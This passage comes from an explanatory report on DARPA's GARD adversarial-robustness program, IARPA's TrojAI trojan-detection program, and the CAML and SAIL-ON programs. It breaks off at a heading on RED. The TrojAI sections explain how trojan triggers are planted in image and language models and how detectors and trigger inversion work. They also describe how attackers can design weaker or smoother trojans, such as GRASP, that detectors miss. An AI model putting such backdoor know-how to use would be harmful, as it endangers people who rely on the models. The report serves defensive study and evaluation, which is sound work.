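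The final target for images was also impossible to meet if the baseline was reasonably good. In this example, even a perfect defence, with an M of 95%, would score only 90/40, or 2.25, against the baseline. A defence can score 3 only if the baseline restores no more than a third of the loss, and 100 only if it restores no more than a hundredth. DARPA evidently expected the baseline to be almost useless for sound and video.

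DARPA also restricted GARD to published attacks, stating that developing new ones was out of scope for its teams. This may have been sensible for a program meant to produce defences, but an adaptive attack is always partly new because it has to fit the defence. The contractor that built the testbed could adapt published attacks to a scenario, so the strength of the tests depended a good deal on how much it adapted them. DARPA listed white-box attacks as an addition for the third phase. But Croce and colleagues assume from the start that the attacker has full knowledge, since a defence that works only while it is secret gives little assurance.

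### What the program found

DARPA's program page, *GARD*, lists the tools that the program's researchers released but gives no scores against the targets. Matt Turek, who had run the XAI program and was deputy director of DARPA's information office by 2024, said at a public event that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise and physical attacks. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, which covered the event, reports no figures to support his claim. The claim cannot be checked without a score, an attack and a baseline.

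With about a year of the program left, Draper told the Open Source Initiative that theory, the program's first objective, was behind practice and that there was "still a long way to go". He compared the subject with encryption, where engineers can relate the length of a key to the security it provides. Nobody could yet make a similar calculation for a defended AI system. He did not expect anyone to find a single defence that would work for ever, and he described the contest with attackers as a game of cat and mouse.

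This was a considerable retreat from the guarantee of robustness in the program's title. In the 2019 announcement, Siegelmann had said that machine learning must be "incapable of being deceived". By the end, DARPA was offering developers the best defences known at the time and a way to replace them as attacks improved. The later aim was more realistic, given how many defences had failed.

### The tools

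In December 2021 DARPA released a set of resources to help researchers test their own defences. DARPA (2021) and Draper's interview describe four main parts:

| Tool | Supplied by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Armory | Two Six Technologies | A testbed for running repeatable evaluations in different scenarios |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | IBM | A library of attacks and defences for developers |
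| APRICOT | MITRE | A dataset for testing object detectors against physical patches |
| Self-study repository | Google Research | Training in how to evaluate a defence properly |

Armory is the tool closest to DARPA's original plan. A user writes a file that names the model, dataset, attack and defence, and Armory runs the evaluation. Because every attack and defence has the same software interface, the user can replace one without rewriting the rest. Armory takes them from IBM's toolbox, which was developed outside GARD. Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine that GARD had "made it better" (*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*).

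APRICOT, a shared dataset of adversarial patches, addresses DARPA's complaint about unrealistic tests. A patch is a printed pattern that an attacker places in a scene to make a system miss an object or mistake it for something else. Physical tests are hard to repeat because the angle, distance and light all affect what the camera records. The dataset lets different teams test their defences on the same patches.

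Google's training material most directly addresses the failures of earlier research. It consists of "test dummies", defences that represent common ideas and that their makers know to be broken. Students practise the fourth step of an evaluation by trying to find what is wrong with each one. No testbed can automate that step, because it requires a person to understand the particular defence. The training is therefore a sign that GARD had come to accept adaptive evaluation, regardless of the solicitation's wording on new attacks.

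Draper hoped the tools would support two communities, developers around IBM's toolbox and testers around Armory. He wanted both to sustain themselves once DARPA's funding ended in 2024, with IBM and Two Six as organisers. Draper said GARD had about 15 partners. Universities had done most of the work on algorithms, and companies had done most of the testing.

### The handover and what became of Armory

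In 2024 Turek said that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools and capabilities to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which was created in 2022 to speed up the use of AI across the department. The office could adapt the tools for military systems, but the handover alone is not evidence that anyone used them. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025 because the program was ending.

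The public record of Armory's development and use is discouraging. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, which tracks the software's development, shows 2,030 changes to the code by 27 contributors over its lifetime and none in the most recent year. It records 227 downloads in a month, some of which may be automated, and only one other project that depends on the software. A notice now reserves this version for GARD's own teams and directs everyone else to a successor, armory-library, which it describes as under active development. Some users will have moved there, so these figures understate total use. The page also lists a related package from the same repository, but it has ten downloads a month.

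IBM's toolbox has done better, at least by Draper's account. He said the Linux Foundation's AI group had recognised it as a "graduated" project because of its activity and growing number of users. The toolbox existed before GARD and had a large company's support, so its survival is weaker evidence of what the program achieved than Armory's would have been.

### Standards from outside the program

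Most of the practices that researchers now associate with careful evaluation came from work that GARD did not fund. In 2019 Carlini and eight co-authors published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences. The version that Croce and Hein cite is dated 14 May, and GARD was not due to start until 1 December, so the program cannot have paid for it. Carlini worked at Google, whose researchers later supplied GARD's training material, so the guidelines probably influenced the program rather than the reverse.

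Croce and Hein called the guidelines seminal but found that even researchers who tried to follow them could fail. They blamed this on the need to adjust the attacks by hand for every new defence. In response, they created AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that work in different ways and need no adjustment. A network gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four.

Tests with AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original researchers had reported for 48 of 49 models from recent papers, all of them without random components. For the remaining model, the result was 0.03 percentage points higher. Accuracy was more than 10 points below the reported figure for 13 models and more than 30 points below it for eight. One model fell from 64% to zero. Several defences that their developers had presented as the best available were weaker than Madry's adversarial training, which fell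 only from 47% to 44%.

RobustBench, which followed in 2020, is a public ranking of defences based on AutoAttack. To enter a defence, researchers must publish a paper about it and share the model, and the organisers run the attacks themselves. This gives the field something close to the neutral scorer that DARPA paid for in speech research. The test images are public, not sequestered, so the difficulty has to come from the attacks. Researchers may build defences that beat only a fixed set of attacks, so the organisers also publish any lower score that an outsider obtains with an adaptive attack. AutoAttack also warns the organisers when its result may be unreliable.

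To get this reliability, the organisers exclude models that behave randomly, give attackers no usable signal about which changes matter, or run a separate optimisation for each image. These features usually make attacks harder to carry out without making the model much more robust, and no standard test can handle them well. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions may bias the ranking. GARD was meant to cover far more, including sound, video and physical objects, but a broad test is much harder for outsiders to run and for readers to interpret.

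None of these projects lists GARD as a funder. Croce and Hein acknowledge funding from the German research ministry and the German Research Foundation. Two of RobustBench's other authors, Vikash Sehwag and Prateek Mittal of Princeton, list the US National Science Foundation, the Army, the Navy and two university funds. American military money therefore supported the ranking, though not through a DARPA program.

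Other researchers took up these tools quickly. *RobustBench* cites papers that had already used its ranking or collection of models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a method for automatically assembling sets of attacks, based largely on AutoAttack and tested on RobustBench's models. AutoAttack had 705 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, against 183 for Armory, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub topics*. AutoAttack had also gone about a year without changes, but that matters less for a fixed set of attacks than for a testbed that users expect to include the latest ones.

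GARD took its baseline defence, its main library of attacks and the practice of adaptive evaluation from existing research. Its own contribution was to test defences in scenarios that included physical attacks, several kinds of input and a measure of the resources each defence needs to run. These additions reasonably addressed DARPA's complaint, but the ranking that outsiders adopted uses still images with small digital changes, the kind of measure DARPA had called simplistic.

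Better standards did not prevent weak evaluations, even in GARD's final phase. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an attack that reduced AI-Guardian's accuracy to zero, although a leading security conference had accepted the defence. The paper calls it "obviously insecure" because its developers had departed significantly from a published checklist for evaluating robustness.

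### Image robustness in 2026

Networks have become much more robust on the most popular test, CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The figures below come from Croce and Hein, from Croce and colleagues, and from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, a study of 186 models from the RobustBench ranking:

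| Model | Accuracy when undisturbed | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Leader in March 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| Leader in Bunzel's study | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Even the best model gets about a quarter of the images wrong under attack, although the images are simple and the changes to them are tiny. On GARD's scale, if an undefended network scores 96% without an attack and close to zero under one, this model recovers 0.78 of the lost accuracy and scores 1.7 when compared with Madry's defence. That would meet one of DARPA's two targets for the second phase and neither target for the third. The comparison is only approximate, because DARPA intended to test on larger and more varied images, which are harder to defend. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, the 30 models in Bunzel's study have an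 average robust accuracy of 46.7%, even though the changes are half as large.

Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy when it is not under attack. Bunzel compared the ImageNet models with undefended networks of the same design and found that, without an attack, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. Researchers almost never report this comparison, so a company deciding whether to use a robust model cannot tell how much accuracy it would lose. In 2019, DARPA included the accuracy of an undefended system that was not under attack in GARD's main score, which would have made the loss visible, but the practice did not spread.

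The newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's study date from 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models to the ranking, perhaps because many of them now work on attacks against language models.

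## How TrojAI built a category from datasets and a leaderboard

GARD's attackers altered a finished model's inputs, but an attacker can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that learns to tell stop signs from speed limit signs. The attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels each one "speed limit sign". The finished network classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, so nothing looks wrong until someone sticks a yellow square on one and the network classifies it as a speed limit sign. The yellow square is the trigger, and IARPA's TrojAI program set out to detect trojans like this one.

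### Research before the program

In the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to BadNets, a 2017 paper on image classifiers. It described networks that did well on ordinary test images but misread a traffic sign with a simple mark on it. The trojan could survive retraining for a new task. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, published shortly afterwards, showed that an attacker could add a trojan to an existing model without its original training data.

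Defences soon followed. Fine-Pruning removed neurons that seemed to serve only the trojan. Neural Cleanse tried to reconstruct a trigger for each answer a network could give, then compared the triggers to decide whether one was suspicious. By the time TrojAI's teams started work in 2020, other researchers had invented the attack, given it two names ("backdoor" and "trojan") and built the first detectors. Reese and colleagues say that the literature was "in its infancy", but researchers could already state the problem clearly.

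IARPA briefed possible applicants for TrojAI on 26 February 2019, about three weeks after DARPA's equivalent meeting for GARD. It published the solicitation on 2 May and took proposals until 25 July. In 2022 it extended the program into a second phase, which covered more kinds of AI and added research on removing trojans. The last test rounds date from late 2024, and the final report is dated 23 January 2026.

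### One question about a finished model

IARPA focused TrojAI on determining whether a finished model contains a trojan, because many organisations get their models from vendors or public websites and cannot see how they were trained. It mostly left out other defences, such as searching the training data for suspicious examples.

Answers to the narrow question were also easy to score, since the evaluators had planted the trojans themselves. They excluded trojans hidden in a network's structure because a buyer could find those by comparing the model with the published design.

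But the evaluators had no real attacks to copy. According to Reese and colleagues, hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", and tests of models from public collections had found no coordinated attack. The program could therefore measure only how well detectors found the kinds of trojan its evaluators had thought of.

### How a test round worked

The program ran as a series of rounds, each on one task, such as classifying traffic signs or recognising malware. A typical round went as follows:

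1. NIST and its partners train a collection of models and put trojans in about half of them.
2. They publish some of the models, which the teams use to build their detectors.
3. Each team packs its detector into a container, a single file that holds the software and everything it needs to run, and sends it to NIST.
4. NIST runs the container on a sequestered test set, using a machine with no internet connection. For each model, the detector returns the probability that it contains a trojan.
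5. NIST posts the scores on a public leaderboard, and the team can try again roughly twelve hours later. The evaluators keep another hidden set, the holdout, to check whether teams have tuned their detectors to the first one.

This is the common task method from speech research, except that teams submitted their software instead of its output. Reese and colleagues explain that if teams had had direct access to the test models, people could have inspected them by hand and worked out which ones contained trojans. IARPA wanted detectors that worked without human help.

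Over the program, the evaluators produced 19,264 models for the rounds, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They had another 28,235 left over, some spares and some not accurate enough to use. Teams got 1,000 published models to learn from in the first round, in June 2020, but only 12 in an April 2024 round on large language models. The evaluators provided fewer partly because language models cost far more to train and partly to encourage methods that didn't depend on hundreds of similar examples.

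Badly trained networks make consistent mistakes, as trojaned ones do, so the evaluators kept accuracy high and used adversarial training to leave fewer ordinary weaknesses that detectors could confuse with trojans. They also put triggers on pictures where they should have no effect, and labelled those pictures correctly. A network trained this way might misread a stop sign with a red shape on it but still read every other sign with the same shape on it. Some triggers worked only in one part of the picture or in one colour, while others changed the whole picture, like a sepia filter.

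### Two ways to score a detector

The program first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises a detector according to how little probability it gave to the truth. If p is the probability that a model contains a trojan, the loss is

loss = −ln(p) for a model with a trojan

loss = −ln(1 − p) for a clean model

A detector's loss on a trojaned model is 0.105 if it assigns a probability of 0.9 that the model is trojaned, and 2.303 if it assigns 0.1. Answering 0.5 every time gives a loss of about 0.69 per model. In the early rounds, the target was an average loss of 0.345, half of that.

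This measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A detector that gives a trojaned model a 0.001 probability of being trojaned receives a loss of 6.9, while one that never goes below 0.05 receives at most 3.0. Teams soon learned to keep their probabilities away from 0 and 1, which improved their scores without making their detectors any better at distinguishing trojaned models from clean ones.

The program therefore switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose a detector gives three trojaned models scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30, and two clean models scores of 0.35 and 0.10. The trojaned model scores higher in five of the six trojaned-clean pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

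Every score in this example is below 0.5, so a buyer who used 0.5 as the threshold would accept all five models as clean. A high ROC-AUC means that a good threshold exists, but someone checking a single model still has to know what it is. A detector can also do much better on ROC-AUC than on cross-entropy. In the August 2020 round, a detector from Indiana University had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 and a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the loss from always answering 0.5.

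NIST's *Results*, the leaderboard's documentation, warns that the cross-entropy scores apply only to the dataset used and do not indicate how good a detector is in general. The February 2021 image round supports this warning. The evaluators calculated that the settings they could vary allowed about 900 million different models, but they had around 300 to analyse.

### Looking for a trojan in the weights

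The teams developed two main detection methods. One, weight analysis, examines a network's weights, the numbers set by training, without running the network. A team computes summaries of the weights in each layer of every published model, such as the largest value, the average and the spread, and uses them to train an ordinary classifier to tell clean models from trojaned ones. The classifier can then classify a new model very quickly.

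A method from the University of California, San Diego, looks for trojans that make a network give one answer, such as "speed limit", to every input that contains the trigger. Such a network has to accept almost anything with the trigger as a speed limit sign, so its last layer has unusually large positive weights for that answer. The researchers add up the weights for each answer and use a standard statistical test to check whether one total is an outlier.

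Weight analysis did very well on small networks. The International Computer Science Institute reported a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in two malware rounds and in one on game-playing agents, but only 0.75 in a round on detecting objects in photographs. The institute also found that detection accuracy fell as the network grew, with the data and the trigger held fixed. A large network has more weights than its task requires, so a trojan can spread across many of them and change each one only slightly.

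The method also depends on having similar models already known to be clean or trojaned. When attackers add a trojan to a published model, a defender can subtract the original weights and examine the difference. Subtraction helps much less when every network starts from its own random weights. Two such networks may do the same thing with their neurons in a different order, so a classifier that compares weights position by position will find no pattern.

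One of the program's methods had this problem with models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition. On networks that read traffic signs, its ROC-AUC was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Sorting the weights within each layer by size, so that the order of the neurons no longer mattered, raised it to 0.90. But sorting also discarded useful information, which lowered the score on one set of TrojAI models from 1.0 to 0.80.

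Even a correct result from weight analysis is only a probability. It doesn't reveal the trigger, so the buyer has nothing to show the supplier as proof.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to recover the trigger itself. For an image classifier, the usual procedure has these steps:

1. Choose an answer that an attacker might want, such as "speed limit".
2. Put a small random patch on several clean pictures of other signs.
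3. Calculate which changes to the patch would push the network towards the chosen answer, and make them.
4. Repeat the third step while keeping the patch as small as possible.
5. Do the same for the other answers. If a tiny patch is enough for one answer and the rest need large ones, the network probably contains a trojan.

The search is slow because any answer could be the attacker's target. K-Arm, a method from the Purdue University group, works on whichever answer looks most promising and periodically returns to the others. This cut scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with two earlier methods. Object detectors are even harder to scan because one photograph contains many objects and the trojan may affect any of them. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours for each model in a round that allowed ten minutes. The group's ODSCAN method discarded unlikely targets early and finished in a few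 hundred seconds.

Language models created another difficulty because a program can't change a word gradually, as it can a pixel's colour. The Purdue group's PICCOLO method replaced each unknown word with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which a program can adjust gradually. For large language models, the group searched for the planted response instead of the trigger. Its BAIT method tries each item in the vocabulary as the first word of a response. If the model then gives each following word a probability close to 1, whatever the user asked, it has probably memorised a planted text.

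These methods usually assume the trigger is small and always the same. They can fail if a model has several triggers for one answer, or if the trigger resembles normal data. An attacker can also design a trojan to defeat them. Researchers in the program built one called GRASP, which makes the network respond less abruptly near the trigger, so the step-by-step search has little to guide it.

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially for larger models. The best scores they report for each method give a more mixed picture:

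| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The February 2023 round used more varied data and network designs than the August 2022 round, and this change hurt weight analysis much more than the other approach. Neither approach did well on network traffic.

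### What a high score left out

The evaluators ran detectors on models from other rounds to see how specialised they had become. Detectors from a team at the company ARM and the University of California, San Diego, did well on the image classifiers of December 2020 but badly on those of August 2020 and February 2021, although all three rounds involved the same kind of task. Detectors from a group that included Purdue and Rutgers became less specialised over time, and some of the later ones still worked on earlier rounds.

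Within a round, early submissions often scored far better on the published models than on the hidden ones, a sign that they had memorised their training examples. The gap showed how much results on the published models alone would have overstated the detectors' performance. Teams did no better on the main test set than on the holdout, so they had not learned the hidden answers through repeated attempts.

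Moving a method from images to language required substantial new work. SRI's detector for game-playing agents needed no adjustment between rounds, though it stayed within one kind of task. It measured how strongly each part of the scene affected an agent's decisions, and it scored 0.99 in one round and 0.98 in a later round with new environments.

The evaluators also found that the teams' detectors complemented one another. For the December 2020 round, they combined 17 detectors from three teams and got a cross-entropy of 0.148. Combinations of detectors from only one team were worse by 0.08 to 0.23 on average. This is good evidence for paying several teams to work on the same problem, as long as someone combines their results.

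In the April 2024 round on language models, Purdue and SRI both achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0, but the test set contained only 12 models and the trojans were simple, each linking a fixed trigger phrase to a fixed response. A model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the last two words as soon as it saw "mercury", which made the trojan easy to spot. In a later round, the trigger made a model answer the question properly and then advertise a fictional product, in different words each time. The perfect scores on the easier trojans don't contradict Reese and colleagues, who call large language models a "security crisis" for which traditional detection is obsolete.

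Nearly all the trojans were also strong. To be included in the April 2024 round, a trojan had to work more than 95% of the time. The Software Engineering Institute, one of the testing partners, pointed out that an attacker might accept a much lower success rate if many people used the model or if the trigger appeared often. A weaker trojan needs fewer poisoned examples and may leave fainter traces. Researchers at Indiana University found that a trojan is easier to detect if slightly altered versions of the trigger also set it off, or if it changes the model's answers when no trigger is present, so a careful attacker would try to avoid both.

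### Natural trojans

The evaluators checked each of the first twelve rounds for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified as trojaned. In nine of the rounds, these made up 4 to 14% of the clean models. A March 2021 round, which tested models that classify reviews as positive or negative, had 36 of them. Half of the 36 were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of eleven datasets in use.

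One explanation is that a network can acquire something like a trojan by accident. If most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, the network may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that. The program's summary calls such weaknesses "natural trojans". The evaluators who studied them preferred "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies intent. They stressed that they had not shown that the misjudged models contained them.

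The role of adversarial training is unclear. The Purdue group found that natural triggers were common in models trained without it. But the evaluators found that the clean models that detectors misclassified had often received more adversarial training than the others. Both findings could be true if adversarial training removes accidental triggers but also makes a network look unusual to a detector.

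Purdue's Ex-Ray method tries to distinguish injected triggers from natural ones. It identifies the features that distinguish two kinds of object, such as two traffic signs, and compares them with the features in a suspected trigger. If they largely match, the trigger is probably natural. Adding Ex-Ray to an existing scanner, ABS, improved accuracy by 17 to 41%.

Natural trojans, which are accidental weaknesses, complicate the program's central question of whether a model contains a trojan. The answer depends partly on what somebody intended, and that intent may leave no trace in the weights. The leaderboard counted an accidental weakness as a false alarm, but a buyer who wants a safe model would probably want to know about it.

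### Removing a trojan

Throwing away a large model because of one trojan is expensive, so the second phase of the program included attempts at repair. The evaluators scored these by a measure they called fidelity:

fidelity = share of the trojan's success removed × share of ordinary accuracy kept

If a repair cuts a trojan's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, the repair's fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For a clean model, fidelity is only the second factor, the fraction of its accuracy that the model keeps after the repair.

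SRI got a fidelity of at least 0.94 on image classifiers. Its method leaves the trojan in place and corrects the network's internal activity as it processes each image. SRI had trained the method on earlier TrojAI models, half of which had trojans, so a defender who faced an unfamiliar attack might do worse.

Attempts to remove trojans from language models achieved very little. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models had trojans. Leaving every model unchanged would have scored 1 on the nine clean models and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.43. The best entry scored 0.52, and after its repairs the trojans still worked about 66% of the time. Two other entries reduced the models to roughly the level of guessing on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as unsolved and say a defender can't be certain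 that a repaired model is clean.

### Whether TrojAI made a category

Reese and colleagues claim that TrojAI's datasets "have become a standard in AI safety research" and that the program helped turn trojans from an academic curiosity into a recognised national security concern. They ran the program, tested for it or received its funding. IARPA had published the data and opened the leaderboard to everyone to involve outside researchers from the start, but they acknowledge that they "had hoped to engage with the research community more than was achieved".

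The late-2024 leaderboard for repairing language models is consistent with that admission. At least four of its seven entries came from teams the program was paying, and a fifth has the same name as NIST's own example software. But researchers could use the data without entering. Carnegie Mellon's XAI team did so as part of another government program, so its example is little evidence of whether researchers without such funding used the data.

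Three later competitions are better evidence that the question spread. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge looks much like a TrojAI round, with four image tasks that each provided 250 models for training, half of them clean and half with trojans. A second challenge in 2023 included planted responses in language models. In the third, held at a 2024 conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, competitors instead received one image classifier with 16 trojans, 4 of them secret, and had to produce recognisable pictures of the triggers. A hundred people then tried to pick each trigger from eight options. With the Software Engineering Institute's entry, 92% recognised a clownfish but only 5% recognised elephant skin, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

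TrojAI probably had some influence on the first two challenges, which adopted its name for the task and its emphasis on detection. But shared tests were already routine in machine learning, and the word "trojan" was in use before the program. TrojAI's teams also borrowed from the challenges, testing weight analysis on models from the first and using planted responses from the second in their own experiments.

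The funded teams added to the literature, and the final report's chapter on trigger inversion alone describes at least sixteen of their published studies. But the field as a whole prefers the word "backdoor" to "trojan". Of about thirty attacks, defences and studies that the report's literature review lists by name, thirteen have "backdoor" in the name and one has "trojan". That one, *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, came before the program. The sample is small, and Reese and colleagues chose it to show how the field developed, not to compare vocabulary. Still, they had good reason to include work that used their program's word.

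The funded teams were no more consistent in their terminology. SRI's titles include *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, while the Purdue group mostly wrote about backdoors. IARPA listed both terms as keywords on a 2024 fact sheet. AI companies that later planted hidden behaviour in language models to study it also called it a backdoor. The review credits BackdoorLLM, which was not a TrojAI project, as one of the first benchmarks for such attacks on language models.

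TrojAI therefore did less to name its field than DARPA's XAI program did. "Trojan detection" became the name of a task within backdoor research, and TrojAI's clearest contribution was defining that task precisely enough to score. Outsiders could copy the format without joining the leaderboard, taking money from IARPA, or calling the whole field "trojan detection."

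## DARPA assurance programs whose names did not become fields

Over four weeks in early 2019, DARPA and IARPA announced at least four AI programs or briefed applicants on them. GARD and TrojAI are the better known. DARPA also announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) on 31 January and the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) on 14 February. In July 2020 it called for research on Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED). CAML, SAIL-ON and RED each concerned a problem that matters for safety, but most work on those problems goes by other names.

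### Machines that report their own competence

A self-driving vehicle may drive well in sunshine and badly in rain without warning its operator. DARPA wanted CAML's systems to tell people how well the systems were likely to perform in current conditions. Defence Online gives an example of a statement one team had in mind: the system has navigated obstacles in rain only 100 times, with 80% accuracy, so the operator should take over.

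SRI, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems won contracts totaling $20.9 million for DARPA's CAML program in September and October 2019, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence (AI)*. DARPA planned three years of research and one year of demonstrations. Its program page, *CAML*, lists the work as complete.

DARPA asked the teams to specify their own metrics for four qualities, which *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) lists as coverage, correctness, fidelity and reliability. Coverage is whether the system has identified everything that affects its competence, and correctness is whether it has correctly identified the effect of each influence. Fidelity is whether it predicts its performance accurately, and reliability is whether it performs at the level it stated.

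*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reports BAE's second-year scores. BAE generated 80,000 simulated images in conditions such as rain, snow and dusk, and used half of them to train a network to judge a car's distance from obstacles. BAE's CAML software then learned which conditions affected the network's accuracy. CAML achieved over 95% coverage, and its fidelity was 80% when it summarised the conditions in a few combinations and 99% when it used them in full detail.

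The lower figure is arguably more relevant, because DARPA wanted statements an operator could understand, and an operator will usually need the summary. BAE also measured its own system in its own simulation. The teams demonstrated their methods on platforms they supplied, so nobody could rank the four by their scores.

BAE measured fidelity with the Brier score, a standard way to check predictions made as probabilities:

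Brier score = average of (predicted probability of success − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and lower scores are better. Suppose a vehicle predicts an 80% chance of success on each of ten runs and succeeds on eight. It scores 0.16. If it had predicted 99% each time, with the same eight successes, it would score about 0.20. A vehicle that predicts 20% each time and succeeds on two of ten runs also scores 0.16 because, as Israelsen and colleagues point out, the score does not measure how well a machine performs.

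Researchers had studied this problem for years under the name calibration. A system is well calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. BAE's first software release, in July 2020, detected environments a system had not been trained for, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*. Most machine learning researchers would call that out-of-distribution detection, another familiar problem.

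### What became of "competency-aware"

Several later papers use DARPA's phrase or one close to it, though not always in DARPA's sense. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) studies "competence-aware systems", which learn from a person's feedback how much supervision they need. For a delivery robot at a crosswalk, competence means the most efficient workable level of supervision, which can range from none to a person taking the controls. That level depends partly on what the person thinks of the robot, whereas DARPA was asking about the machine's own chances of success.

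Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, are closer to DARPA's meaning. They define a model's competency on an image as the probability that its answer is correct, and estimate a lower limit for it:

competency ≥ P(correct, if the image resembles the training data) × P(the image resembles the training data)

If a network assigns 95% confidence to its answer but there is only a 20% chance that the image is of a familiar kind, the limit is 0.95 × 0.20, or 0.19. The first factor concerns calibration and the second out-of-distribution detection, so the formula combines two older subjects.

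The researchers tested the idea on a simulated lunar vehicle that met astronauts and equipment missing from its training images. Across 50 trials, a planner with no estimate of competency collided in 70%. One that used a single score for the whole image collided in only 4%, but it retreated so often that it reached its goal in 10% of trials. The best planner also mapped which parts of the image were unfamiliar and steered around them. It too collided in 4% of trials, and it always reached its goal. DARPA found the same overcaution in its Assured Autonomy vehicles as in the second planner.

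Pohland and Tomlin present their work as research on uncertainty, out-of-distribution detection and anomaly detection. They compare their overall score with twelve methods from research on uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection. A researcher looking for rival methods would therefore have to search under those older names. Pohland and Tomlin use "competency-aware" to describe what their vehicle does, not to name a research field.

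The phrase is still in use. *Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (Valiente and Pilly, 2024) pairs it with "metacognition", a term from psychology for awareness of one's own thinking. It also appears in the title of a University of Florida work, *Competency Awareness Using Null Space Projections* (Cook, 2025). But the phrase is made of ordinary words, so, as with "assured autonomy", its use is weak evidence of DARPA's influence.

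Specialists have not settled on one name either. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023), which DARPA funded, cites related work on "proficiency self-assessment" and "machine self-confidence". Israelsen and colleagues cite a survey that treats competency self-assessment as a special class of explainable AI problem, which would put CAML's subject under the name of a better-known DARPA program. They also write that the problem "hasn't been defined clearly", more than five years after DARPA announced a program on it.

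### SAIL-ON and the testing of surprises

SAIL-ON was about machines that meet something nobody prepared them for. In the solicitation, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), a situation is novel if it violates an assumption, stated or unstated, about the world in which a system acts. DARPA complained that researchers usually invented the surprises on which they tested their own systems, so it gave the two jobs to different teams:

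1. One team takes a task that existing AI does well, such as chess or poker, and writes a novelty generator, software that changes the task.
2. Other teams build agents, systems that choose their own actions, to cope with such changes.
3. During a test, the generator alters something. In poker, sevens might suddenly become wild.
4. As play continues, the evaluators record whether the agent has recognised the change and how well it is now playing.

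Each agent had to handle several different tasks, so a team could not succeed by mastering poker alone. A separate government team checked the results. The 42-month program began in November 2019 and was due to end in 2023. A team from the University of Southern California and Purdue, which used Monopoly, received an initial $1.2 million, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020). UC Irvine's *ICS Researchers Receive $1.6M DARPA Grant to Advance Machine Learning* describes another team, led by SRI.

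The teams depended on one another more than the XAI teams did. Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, who built an agent called OpenMIND, thanked groups at the University of Texas at Dallas, the Australian National University, Washington State University and the Naval Research Laboratory for making objective evaluations possible. DARPA also encouraged teams to open-source their software.

However, a test of novelty is less useful once its generator is public, because developers can train against it and the changes it produces are no longer novel. Even knowing that the rules of poker will change helps an agent's developers a great deal, whereas knowing that hidden recordings contain speech is of little help in building a speech recogniser. DARPA saw this danger and preferred generators that produced unpredictable changes to ones that picked from a long list, but developers could still tell roughly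 what to expect from the program's ranking of types of novelty.

The nearest existing research was on open-set recognition, in which a classifier must detect inputs that belong to none of its known categories. DARPA wrote in the solicitation that "a handful of researchers" had recently taken up the subject, and gave the example of spotting letters among images of digits. It considered such methods too narrow because they could not handle changes in goals or rules. The narrower problem still goes by its own names. For example, the lunar vehicle's encounter with an astronaut would count as novelty by DARPA's definition, but Pohland and Tomlin call it an out-of-distribution input.

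### RED and the tracing of attacks

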